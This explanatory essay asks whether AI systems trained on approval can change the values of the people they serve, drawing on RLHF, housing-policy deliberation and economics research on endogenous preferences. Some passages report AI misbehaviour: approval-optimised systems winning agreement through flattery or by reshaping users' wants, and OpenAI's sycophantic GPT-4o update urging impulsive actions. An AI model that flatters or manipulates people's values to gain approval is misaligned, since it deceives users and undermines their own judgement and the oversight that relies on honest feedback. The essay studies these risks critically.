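# Whether AI can shape human values through deliberation and dependence

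## The argument and its terms

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches treat human preferences as fixed targets. On this view, the preferences exist before the system is introduced, and the task is to discover and satisfy them. But people acquire many of their values by learning from others, arguing with them and relying on them, and AI systems have started to take part in all three. A system might therefore change the values its builders wanted it to serve, which would make people's approval of the result hard to interpret.

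In an invented case, a town is short of housing, and its council asks an AI system to find a policy that residents will accept. The system drafts a plan for four-storey blocks near the railway station. Residents rate the draft and write down what they dislike about it. The system then writes a new draft, and between rounds it answers residents' questions about the plan. Approval rises from 40 per cent in the first round to 70 per cent in the fifth, and the council adopts the plan.

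The extra thirty points of approval may well have come from improvements to the policy. Perhaps the fifth draft moves the tallest block away from the primary school and reserves some flats for people who already work in the town, and many of the early objectors would have voted for that from the start. But the residents could also have changed. Five rounds of conversation with a patient, well-informed system could have left them thinking differently about rents, caring less about the look of the old streets, or tired of objecting. We can't tell from the approval figures which explanation is right, because any change in the residents happened over the same weeks as the changes to the text. Both can also happen at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system drafted common-ground statements for small groups, the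 revised statements won more approval and the groups ended up less divided.

### What might have changed

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The ratings show only that most residents now prefer the plan to no plan. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to preference rankings because a ranking carries no information about its justification or social meaning.

A value is a lasting commitment about what matters that a person uses to judge options, conduct and sometimes their own desires. One resident may hold that people who grew up in the town should be able to afford to stay there, while another may hold that nobody should build over a street their grandparents would recognise. A belief is a view about how things are or what would happen, such as that new flats would bring rents down. A preference for the plan can rest on a value, a belief, habit or the wording of the question.

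Approval could rise through a change in beliefs alone, without a change in values. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025), in *The Folk Economics of Housing*, surveyed urban and suburban residents in the United States three times and found that only a minority expected a large increase in the regional housing supply to lower prices or rents. The respondents held these beliefs weakly and inconsistently, as people do with questions they have hardly thought about. In an experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024), they tested four ways of informing Americans about housing markets. Several raised both economic understanding and support for looser building rules, with modest standardised effects of 0.15 to 0.3. The most effective, an advocacy group's educational video, had two to three times the effect of typical political messaging. A resident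 who has always wanted young people to be able to stay could learn that more flats would help, and approve the plan for that reason.

Housing disputes involve values too. In *Agent City Hall*, an MIT Media Lab project, Li describes zoning debates as reflecting deeper disagreements about fairness, identity and neighbourhood change. If a resident stops caring about the old street, no fact about rents explains the change. The line between values and factual beliefs is not always sharp. The people Elmendorf and colleagues surveyed held stable views that developers and landlords were to blame for high prices, and blame is partly a causal claim and partly a moral one.

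*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) shows why the distinction matters to anyone designing such a system. When a person is misinformed, the system can aim at what they would prefer if they knew more. That approach gives no guidance when an informed person's values change, because the person then has an earlier and a later set of informed preferences, and the designer needs some further reason to serve one over the other.

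An institution is a durable set of rules, roles and expectations, such as the council or the public hearing where residents used to object to building plans. The rating rounds would become an institution if the town used them for every decision. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons about what to do. For the argument below, it is genuine only if reasons can change anyone's view and no outcome, including agreement, is fixed in advance. The council asked for agreement from the start, which is one reason to doubt that the five rounds qualify, however courteous and informative they were.

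Approval is a favourable rating, whereas consent is agreement that authorises someone to act. The council treats a 70 per cent approval rating as consent when it adopts the plan.

A person or institution depends on another when they cannot easily do without the other's judgement, help or company. If a town relies on an AI system for ten years and stops hiring planners, its council will depend on the system. A resident who can no longer weigh a proposal without consulting the system also depends on it. That resident may still check the system's reasons, but someone who accepts its verdict simply because the system gave it goes further and defers to it.

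### Training on approval

The system in the example would be built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word in a passage. It writes by predicting one word after another. A model trained only to predict gives plausible continuations, but these are often poor answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one such model being given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with stray web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

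Developers therefore train the model further on people's choices between two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines the usual mathematical treatment, in which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. The scores don't include people's reasons for choosing, so an answer that met a need and one that flattered can get the same score. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

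Developers no longer rely only on ratings in the final stage of training a model. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, they can reward correctness directly. A housing policy can't be checked against a correct answer, so a developer who wants a system to do well at the council's task has little besides people's approval to train it on.

"Optimised consent" here means agreement obtained by a process that selects whatever produces agreement, including changes in the people who agree. The term is not established. The nearest phrase in the literature may be "consensus optimization", which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) uses in reporting a critic's worry that searching for statements people will endorse conflicts with deliberation itself. Optimised consent need not involve manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning.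 The process may select accurate information about rents if that persuades residents, but it will select flattery just as readily if flattery works better.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Values depend partly on the settings in which people learn, deliberate and rely on one another.
2. AI is becoming part of those settings.
3. Systems selected for approval can gain it by changing people as well as by serving them.
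4. Consent gained by changing people lacks the authority of consent reached through deliberation.
5. So approval alone cannot show that AI serves human values.

The first two premises explain how an AI system could change what people value. The conclusion, which is the last step, depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. Each premise is open to dispute.

A critic of premise 1, that values depend on settings, can hold that only surface preferences change while deeper values do not. The apparent change may also be an artefact of measurement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines shifts in people's moral preferences over time. Someone who answers a moral question differently in March and in June may have changed their mind, or may just be answering inconsistently.

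Few people would deny that AI is entering these settings (premise 2). In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) writes that it is transforming how citizens learn, assemble and deliberate. City proceedings in Washington, D.C. have used a conversational AI platform since July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). The dispute is over how much AI shapes people's values compared with other influences. It can be part of a town's deliberations and still affect residents' values less than their families or the local newspaper do.

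The claim that systems can win approval by changing people (premise 3) has a formal basis. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences shift under a system's influence, and finds that common training practices, including standard reward modelling, most resemble objectives that reward the system for influencing what users want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to trust a better-aligned model, which makes the model more likely to shape their values. Both papers support the claim that AI can shape human values. Whether deployed systems do so, and how strongly, is an empirical question, and people's values may prove hard to change.

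The premise about authority (premise 4) is a moral claim, and taken literally it is too strong. Deliberation also changes people, and is largely meant to. Kanwal and Tran observe that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, for instance through moral education or public health work on smoking, and that people widely accept this. So change alone cannot deprive consent of its authority. The premise has to mean change that comes about in the wrong way, and the argument then depends on specifying which ways are wrong. Someone could also reject the premise outright and hold that a person's agreement is binding whatever its history, as long as the person stands by it on reflection.

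Because of the word "alone", the conclusion (step 5) still allows approval to be good evidence in many cases, especially where a system had little chance to influence the people who rated it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the point in terms of preferences in *Constructive Alignment*, a later version of their paper. They argue that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, the definition does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

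In one well-documented case, users' approval misled a developer, though nobody has shown that users' values changed. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model that validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days and called the launch "the wrong call".

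### Ammann's version

Nora Ammann explicitly anticipated the argument in a series of online essays on what she calls the value change problem. Her three premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how people's values change. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) defends the first, and the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states all three. She judges a change's legitimacy by how far the person directs it. She concludes that developers must keep AI systems from causing illegitimate changes and also from blocking legitimate ones.

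She devotes most of her effort to malleability. She argues that values can change by replacement, as when someone revises their view of animals and gives up meat; by development, as when a person who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well; or by refinement, as when someone who took honesty to mean saying nothing false extends it to misleading people with true statements. Her main argument is that human minds are limited, so nobody is born with a complete picture of everything they might encounter. People therefore face new situations on which they have no evaluative stance, and forming one changes their values. The housing case is a small example, since few residents will have had any view on how much say an AI system should have over their town.

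Ammann also considers the objection that only shallow values change, in service of fundamental ones that stay fixed. On this view, a man who learns to love poetry has only found a new means to pleasure. She replies that the theory explains too much, because one can always invent a deeper constant to explain away any change. She adds that knowing the man seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz. This is a good answer to the claim that the deepest values never change, but it does little against the more modest claim that some values are much harder to change than others, which she accepts.

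Ammann's conclusion is about what AI systems do to people's values, whereas step 5 of the numbered argument is about what approval can prove. Her version also covers a failure that the numbered argument omits. Suppose the council, anxious to avoid influencing anyone, told the system to hold residents to their first-round answers and ignore whatever they said afterwards. No one could accuse it of manufacturing consent. But if a resident listened to a neighbour's account of being priced out and came to care about it, the system would still be acting on the values she had held five rounds earlier.

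## Evidence that surroundings change what people value

Ammann based her case that values are malleable mainly on the limits of human minds. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have tried to measure changes in values by following people whose surroundings changed or by comparing similar people in different surroundings. The studies below, none of which involves AI, bear on the argument's first premise, that people's values depend partly on their surroundings.

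For most of their discipline's history, economists took people's wants as given and asked how well markets or governments satisfied them. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) traces this habit to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. An endogenous preference is one that an institution has helped to produce, which makes it hard to judge the institution by how well it satisfies preferences. If a market and a state ration office lead people to want different things, each may look good by the standards of the people who grew up with it.

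Bowles reviewed evidence that economic institutions affect how people see a choice, whether they do things for their own sake or for a reward, which norms benefit those who follow them, what people learn from their daily tasks and how they raise their children. He thought most of these effects plausible, but conceded that few had evidence that "will convince a confirmed skeptic".

### Changed behaviour and changed values

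Someone who bargains hard at the market in the morning and lends her neighbour money in the evening need not have changed her values at lunchtime. She sees the two situations differently. Bowles calls this construal, a term he takes from social psychology, and he separates it from a change in what people want. He also separates both from the plain effect of incentives, as when a person works harder because the pay is better. His test for a changed preference is whether it travels: it should help to explain what people do in situations unlike the one in which they acquired it. (He uses "preference" broadly, for any lasting reason for behaviour, so his test covers values too.)

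Many laboratory experiments show that surroundings change people's behaviour without showing that they change people's values. In one experiment that Bowles describes, Hoffman and colleagues had pairs of players share ten dollars. One player proposed a split, and in some versions the other could refuse it, which left both with nothing. Proposers offered significantly less when the experimenters called the game an "exchange" and had them earn their position by doing well on a trivia quiz than when the experimenters assigned positions at random and told players to divide the money. The quiz probably hadn't altered anyone's values. Bowles concludes that market-like situations bring out selfish behaviour people were already capable of, without making them more selfish by nature. Carpenter (2005) goes further in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, finding that competition encouraged opportunism and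 that the market institution itself also lowered participants' regard for others. But researchers would have to follow participants after they left the market to show that this change lasted.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a more durable effect. The researchers followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks and had six of them introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six, and parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. A common explanation is that the fine led parents to see lateness as a service they could pay for rather than an imposition on the teachers, and that they kept this view after the fine ended. The study recorded arrival times, so it shows only a change in behaviour. Still, it suggests that a new way of seeing a situation can outlast the rule that caused it,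 and that construal is therefore less superficial than the contrast with values implies.

Payment can have a similar effect. Bowles cites Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who found that Swiss citizens became less willing to host a nuclear waste facility when offered compensation. He also cites Upton's field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. An offer of money made people who had often given blood substantially less likely to donate, while its effect on people with little history of giving was positive but small and could have been chance. Bowles warns against reading this as a case against markets, because punishments, admonitions and close supervision also seem to weaken people's own motives. A later survey of 50 experiments, *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011), found that such effects were common, though incentives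 could also strengthen social motives.

One experiment in Bowles's review tested whether what people learn in one setting carries over to a similar one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had groups of five play a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund. Some groups played the standard version, where a selfish player gives nothing. Others played a version whose payoffs made it in each player's own interest to give everything. After eight rounds, all the groups played the standard version for seven more. Among groups that could talk before each round, players who had switched versions gave significantly less than those who had played the standard version throughout, and in questionnaires they showed less concern with fairness. The experimenters argued that players who never face a moral dilemma get no practice in moral reasoning. The players' motives changed as well as their conduct,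 but the experiment tracked the change for only seven rounds.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports on money-sharing games played in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In the game where recipients could refuse an offer, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Cooperation was higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on working with others, so the earlier findings don't show that markets make whole societies selfish. The study compared groups at one time, so it can't show whether trade made people more generous or whether generous people found it easier to trade. Players may also simply have applied the manners of everyday exchange to the game.

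Random assignment would help to settle the direction of causation. *Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities?* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which a local organisation gives villagers weekly motorbike rides to the largest market in the city of Kananga. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, paying workers by tournament strengthened their deontological commitments, meaning their belief that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Such commitments are closer to values than offers in a sharing game are, and critics of markets usually fear the opposite effect.

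### Work, regimes and markets

Over three decades, Kohn and his collaborators studied how the freedom employees had to direct their own work related to what they valued elsewhere. Bowles reports their surveys of employed men in Japan, the United States and Poland, which found that men with more self-direction at work also valued it more in their leisure and in raising their children. Independent-minded men may seek out independent jobs, so Kohn's group used data that followed people over time to estimate the influence in each direction. They found that jobs and values affected each other, and the effect of the job on the person was robust. This is unusually direct evidence about values, because it includes what men wanted for their children as well as what they wanted at work. However, it rests on a statistical model rather than an experiment that assigned men to jobs.

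Karasek had a cleaner source of change in Sweden, where employers redesigned many jobs between 1968 and 1974. When workers' jobs became more passive or more active, their leisure and political activity changed in the same direction. The pattern was significant in eight of nine subgroups. Karasek measured behaviour rather than values, but it was behaviour outside work, as Bowles's test requires.

The division of Germany placed the whole population of the East under a different economic system. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a household survey that asked, in 1997 and 2002, who should provide financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, for families and for people needing care. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The sample had about 11,400 yearly responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans.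 East Germans favoured the state more, even after the economists adjusted for income, age, education and occupation, and the difference was largest among older people. In the 1997 survey, the gap was roughly 15 to 18 percentage points.

Self-interest explains part of the gap. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and gained from redistribution. Beliefs also contributed, since East Germans were much more likely to think that social conditions, rather than effort, decide how people fare. Someone who comes to believe that can want more from the state without any change in values. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that being used to state provision had an effect. The study therefore shows a lasting change in policy preferences that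 reflects some change in beliefs and probably some change in values, but the survey can't determine how much of each.

Selective migration is a more serious worry. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19 million. If those who left disliked an active state, those who stayed would have favoured one even if Communism had changed nobody's views. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone explained the difference, each person's views would have stayed the same after reunification, but individual East Germans moved towards western views between 1997 and 2002. They expected the gap to close almost completely in 20 to 40 years if the pace held. About two thirds of that change would come from people changing their minds, and the rest from the old dying and the young coming of age.

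Convergence later slowed. Among the 2,327 people who answered the survey's questions all three times, most recently in 2017, there was no significant further convergence after 2002. Nearly all the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. At that later rate, the gap over security in illness would take about another century to close. Some young adults born after reunification to eastern parents still leaned towards the state, so the regime's influence had reached people who never lived under it.

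This later wave weakens the reply about migration, because migration could more plausibly have produced a gap that stops closing within individuals. The age pattern doesn't separate the regime's effect from migration's either, since the oldest East Germans had lived longest under Communism but had also had the best chance to leave. The movement between 1997 and 2002 is still good evidence that adults can change, but it is less clear how much of the original gap the regime created.

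Random assignment removes the problem that people may choose surroundings that already suit their values, but so far it has only worked with much smaller changes in surroundings. In *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, Margalit and Shayo (2017) recruited a national sample in Britain and gave 1,560 people £50 each to invest over six weeks. Some traded real company stocks, others traded assets tied to the results of American sports teams, and some played with fantasy money. About six in ten participants had never invested in the stock market. The experimenters measured social and political attitudes in a separate survey, with a different design and invitation, so that participants would not guess the connection and give the answers they thought were wanted.

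Investors moved to the right on an index of views on economic fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success, by 9 to 12 per cent of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. The shift was 11 to 14 per cent for people who traded company stocks with real money, and too small to distinguish from zero for those with sports assets or fantasy money. Among the real-stock group, support for letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, or almost a third. Most of the effect was still there a year later, according to *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, Margalit and Shayo's VoxEU article on the finished study.

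That is a striking result for a six-week exercise with £50, although the shift would have to be eight to eleven times as large to move an average Labour voter to the average Conservative position. The evidence about what changed is again mixed. The investors' tolerance of risk did not change in any way that could account for the shift, and the performance of their investments made little difference. They did become more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully, which is a change in belief rather than in values, and Margalit and Shayo think this may explain the wider shift. If the participants had become less concerned about people in difficulty, their views on unemployment spending should have changed too, but they did not. Most likely, the investors learned something about markets and adjusted their politics to fit, and perhaps their idea of fairness also changed somewhat.

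### School and childhood

The studies so far concern mostly adults. Many people would expect the young to change more easily, and governments have often acted on that expectation. China introduced new textbooks between 2004 and 2010, in some provinces earlier than in others. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni and colleagues, 2017) used this difference in timing to compare Peking University students who had used the old books with students of nearly the same age who had used the new ones. The new books left students with more favourable views of how China is governed, a different idea of democracy and more doubt about free markets, which were largely the changes officials had wanted. These changes in political attitudes and beliefs lasted at least until university, but evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed.

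A German trial gives better evidence of a change in values. Kosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, randomly offered primary-school children a volunteer mentor, who spent time with the child regularly for about a year. Prosociality, a mixture of generosity, trust and helpful everyday behaviour, rose in the children who got the offer compared with those who did not, and the difference was still present two years after the programme ended. The effect was large enough that it could close the gap in prosociality between children from poorer and better-off families. Incentives and setting can't easily explain the result, because the rewards for generosity had not changed and the effect outlasted the mentoring. It seems to have come from close contact with an adult who behaved generously.

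### The case for stability

These findings come from unusual circumstances, such as the fall of a state or a field experiment, so they may overstate how plastic most people's values are. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined whether adults' attitudes change lastingly in ordinary life, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The same people answered each question three times over four years. If people update their views, those who change their answer between the first and second interviews should tend to keep the new answer at the third, whereas people with settled dispositions should drift back. For most questions, the answers fitted settled dispositions better. Persistent change did occur, more often among younger people and on prominent public issues.

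The method separates lasting changes from inconsistent answers, so it addresses the worry about noise in the first premise. It also fits the German survey, where adults' views changed for a few years and then almost stopped changing. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, had earlier found support in American election surveys for the "impressionable years" hypothesis, which holds that people's political attitudes are open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterwards.

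But stable attitudes in stable surroundings are weak evidence about what would happen if the surroundings changed. Most of the Americans in the survey presumably kept the same friends, work and neighbourhood from one interview to the next, which may partly explain why their views were stable. The impressionable-years finding has the same ambiguity, since people in their early twenties are also leaving home and starting work. Margalit and Shayo's investors were adults in a familiar country, and one new activity was enough to shift their views. The shift was a tenth of the gap between two parties, which is compatible with a good deal of stability and so doesn't refute the sceptic, but it does count against the idea that adult views are fixed.

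Twin studies support a different kind of scepticism, which holds that people's values owe much to their genes. Researchers compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes, assuming that families and schools treat fraternal twins about as similarly as identical ones. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), Alford, Funk and Hibbing used this method and found that genetic differences accounted for a substantial part of the variation in Americans' political attitudes, but less of the variation in party loyalty.

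Such studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Surroundings can still alter a highly heritable trait. Height is strongly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries as people ate better. Similarly, genes could explain most of the variation in political attitudes within East Germany and within West Germany, even if the two regimes caused all of the average difference between the two populations. Heritability implies that people in the same surroundings will not all come to value the same things. An influence that changes the average may affect some people greatly and others not at all.

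Bowles himself thought people were only partly malleable. He noted studies in which measured personality traits stayed stable over long periods, and he allowed that genes contribute to preferences, though he thought learning mattered more. We would also expect anything that counts as a value to be somewhat stable.

### What carries over to AI

The studies support the first premise in a moderate form. The best evidence of change is for views about markets, fairness and the duties of the state, and for generosity in children. In these areas, values mix with beliefs about how the economy works or how other people behave. None of the studies tested whether an adult who abhors cruelty, or is devoted to a religion, can lose that commitment through a change of job or a few weeks of trading. Children and young adults appear to change more readily than older people, but the comparison is rough because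 no study gave both groups the same treatment. Breer and Locke, whose experiments Bowles cites, changed a range of attitudes in under four hours by giving people different sets of tasks, while the change in the investors took six weeks. Changes have lasted for a year after the investing experiment and two years after the mentoring, and the German gap has persisted for decades after the East German state ended.

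The well-known cases probably overstate how much an ordinary change in surroundings affects people. Researchers tend to study settings where they expect an effect, and a study that finds one is easier to publish and more likely to become famous.

These older studies are a poor guide to how strongly AI would affect people's values. An employer controls a worker's wages and most of the working day, and the East German state also controlled schools and television. A chatbot has no such control over most of its users, which could make its influence weaker. But it can respond to each person's last objection, which a textbook or trading platform does not do, and that could make its influence stronger. The older evidence doesn't show which difference matters more.

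Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. He cites Labov's research in Philadelphia, which found that people picked up their way of speaking from friends and rivals rather than from teachers or radio announcers. Studies of shopping habits similarly found that personal contact did more than advertising to make people switch brands. If values spread like this, an AI system's influence may depend on whether people see it as more like a friend or more like a broadcast, and research that predates such systems can't settle that.

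The older studies give a sense of scale for the thirty-point rise in approval in the invented town. The policy shift that Margalit and Shayo highlight was 7.5 points. If talking to the council's system changed residents about as much as trading stocks changed the investors, something else would have to explain most of the rise. But that assumption is very uncertain, because the trading platform wasn't designed to win anyone's approval.

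## How values and institutions shape each other

The studies of workplaces, markets and regimes traced how people's surroundings influence their values, but values also shape institutions. A public hearing works only if residents think it worth attending and the losers accept the result, and residents learn both attitudes partly by going to hearings. In *Culture and Institutions*, Alesina and Giuliano (2015) reviewed research on both directions of influence. They define culture as the values and beliefs that groups pass on largely unchanged between generations, and they count only formal rules, such as laws and regulations, as institutions, because otherwise norms would belong to both categories and the two could not be measured separately.

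In the early 1970s, Italy's central government set up fifteen regional governments, intending them to work alike, but those in the centre and north did better than those in the south. Putnam and his colleagues attributed this to differences in trust and civic participation, which they traced to the self-governing cities of the Middle Ages. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales later found that Italian cities that were once self-governing still have more of this "social capital". If this account is right, a medieval institution created civic habits that outlived it by centuries and affected how well a modern institution worked. But the evidence is a correlation. Alesina and Giuliano point out that geography made some cities better able to hold off the emperor, so the self-governing cities may have differed from the rest to begin with.

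They also describe a model by the same three economists of how trust or mistrust can sustain itself. Parents who distrust strangers pass this on to their children, who then avoid trading with strangers and never find out how trustworthy strangers are. Children who learn to trust find out by trading. Because each pattern carries over to the next generation, a temporary shock to trust can move a society permanently from one to the other.

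### The Kuba Kingdom

Scholars disagree about whether good institutions produce good values. Several have argued something like this, including the historian Eugen Weber, who held that the nineteenth-century French state turned a diverse population into citizens used to paying taxes and serving in the army. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in Central Africa.

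In the early seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam united a group of villages and small chieftaincies into the Kuba Kingdom. The kingdom had an unwritten constitution, courts with juries, a police force and taxes. It expanded until it reached the rivers around it. The peoples on either side of the Kasai river descended from the same earlier migration into the region, but the central Kuba lived inside the kingdom and the Lele lived outside it. If the river, rather than an older difference between the groups, determined who came under the state, then comparing their descendants shows how the state affected their norms.

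The researchers had people play two games for money. In one, following the rules cost the player money, and cheating could be detected across a group but not in any one person. In the other, players divided a sum in private and could steal some of it. People of Kuba ancestry cheated more and stole more. This held in the full sample of 499 people and in the closer comparison of 61 central Kuba with 44 Lele.

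Lowes and colleagues explain the result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children behave but not why. If police and courts will keep a child honest anyway, parents have less reason to teach honesty. The effect resembles Bowles's evidence that payment weakened people's own motives, but it works over generations. Consistent with the model, Kuba parents rated obedience and rule-following as less important to teach than other parents did. The groups did not differ significantly on imagination or originality.

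The study also offers a hint that values shape institutions. The gap between Kuba and non-Kuba was wider in the close comparisons than in the full sample. Lowes and colleagues infer that groups with stronger norms of rule-following were more likely to build centralised states, which would hide part of the state's effect in looser comparisons. They looked for other explanations, including income, migration and treatment by colonial and later governments, and found no support for them. Still, the closest samples are small, the study covers only one kingdom, and its design can't separate the effects of the courts, taxes and police.

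### How values pass between generations

The trust model and the explanation of the Kuba result both depend on what parents teach. Economists still use a model of this teaching from Bisin and Verdier (2001), *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. The model has two traits, a and b, which might be "always keep the rules" and "bend them when it pays". A share q of adults have trait a, and each adult has one child. A parent with trait a passes it on directly with probability d_a, and a parent with trait b does so with probability d_b. If the parent fails, the child copies a random adult, who has trait a with probability q.

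The child of an a parent therefore acquires a with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q. The child of a b parent acquires a only if the parent fails and the role model has a, which happens with probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting the two kinds of family by their shares gives

next q = q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q

and this simplifies to

next q = q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

If both kinds of parent are equally effective at passing on their trait, q stays constant, because as many children lose each trait as gain it. If d_a is 0.6 and d_b is 0.4, trait a's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation. If those values stay fixed, trait a eventually spreads to the whole population.

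In reality, minorities often keep their values for centuries. Bisin and Verdier account for this by letting parents choose how much effort to put into teaching their values. Parents in the model want children who share their values because they judge their children's lives by those values, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". Parents in a large majority can rely on neighbours to pass on their values. Minority parents can't, so they teach harder. In the simplest version, the cost of teaching rises with the square of the effort, and q is the share of the population with trait a. A parent with trait a chooses effort d_a = (1 − q)V_a, where V_a measures how much that parent would mind having a child with trait b. A parent with trait b chooses d_b = qV_b. The two efforts are equal when q = V_a/(V_a + V_b), and the population settles there with both traits surviving.

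Institutions can enter the model through V. For example, a court that reliably enforces contracts may make honesty more profitable, and so change how much parents mind raising a dishonest child. The spread of a trait also changes who holds political power, and those people can change the institutions. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) reviews models that combine these two effects. Such a model can reach a joint equilibrium, in which parents under the existing institutions pass on values in the same proportions as before, and people with those values keep the institutions as they are.

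In most of these models, values and institutions reinforce each other, so two societies that start with slightly different values can end up far apart. Greif and Tabellini use such a model to compare China and Europe over the past thousand years. In their account, people in China felt bound mainly to their kin, so clans organised cooperation, and clan life strengthened loyalty to kin. Europeans also felt obligations to strangers, so cooperation was organised by guilds and self-governing cities, which strengthened that wider morality. The Kuba result belongs to a smaller group of cases in which strong institutions weaken values that would otherwise serve the same purpose.

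The theory that values and institutions form a joint equilibrium is well developed and fits some histories. The evidence for it is weaker, because economists have mostly built models of it to match historical narratives they already knew. Bisin and Verdier call for versions that yield numerical predictions.

### An AI system among the role models

The transmission model makes it easy to see what an AI system could change. The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose AI takes the place of a fraction m of the role models that children copy, and that a child who copies it acquires trait a with probability r. A child whose parent fails now acquires a with probability (1 − m)q + mr, which equals q + m(r − q). If both kinds of parent succeed with the same probability d, then

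next q = q + (1 − d)m(r − q).

If d is 0.5, m is 0.4 and r is 0.9, and half the population starts with trait a, the share with the trait, q, rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58 in the first generation, 0.64 in the second and about 0.70 in the third. The gap between q and r shrinks by a fifth each generation, so the share drifts towards 90 per cent. A smaller m slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With m at 0.1, the share reaches only 56 per cent after three generations. If r always equals q, so that the system passes on traits in the proportions it finds them, the share stays the same.

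The calculation leaves out parents' reactions, which are central to the original model. Suppose parents with either trait choose their effort as Bisin and Verdier describe, with V equal to 1, which gives the same starting value of 0.5 for d. The AI system raises the chance that a child picks up trait a outside the home from 0.5 to 0.66. In response, parents with trait b raise their rate of success to 0.66, and parents with trait a let theirs fall to 0.34. The share of people with trait a then stays at exactly one half. Whether the effects cancel exactly depends on how much parents care. If V is 0.5, their response only reduces the first generation's rise from 12 points to 8.

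So the drift in the model ranges from large to none, depending on whether parents notice what the system conveys and are able to make the effort to counter it. The b parents in the example avoid the drift only by working harder than before. They would also struggle if their children used the system at home, because it would then affect d as well as the choice of role model.

The model also leaves out other things that matter, such as adults changing their minds. An AI system is unlikely to convey the same trait at the same rate for three generations, because developers replace their models within months or years. Its r might also depend on q, because a system that simply repeated the majority view would enlarge any majority. People also hold many values at once. According to work by Wu and Zhang that Bisin and Verdier review, when there are three traits, moderates can disappear if people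 at each extreme mind the other extreme at least twice as much as they mind the middle. *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2026) extends the approach to identities that combine several characteristics, and gives conditions under which societies converge on narrow identities built around religion, ethnicity or race.

### Institutions that need people

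The illustration kept institutions fixed, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they change. It argues that people could lose control over their societies through many small, locally sensible decisions to use AI, without any AI system seizing power. Nora Ammann, whose essays on value change appeared earlier, is a co-author.

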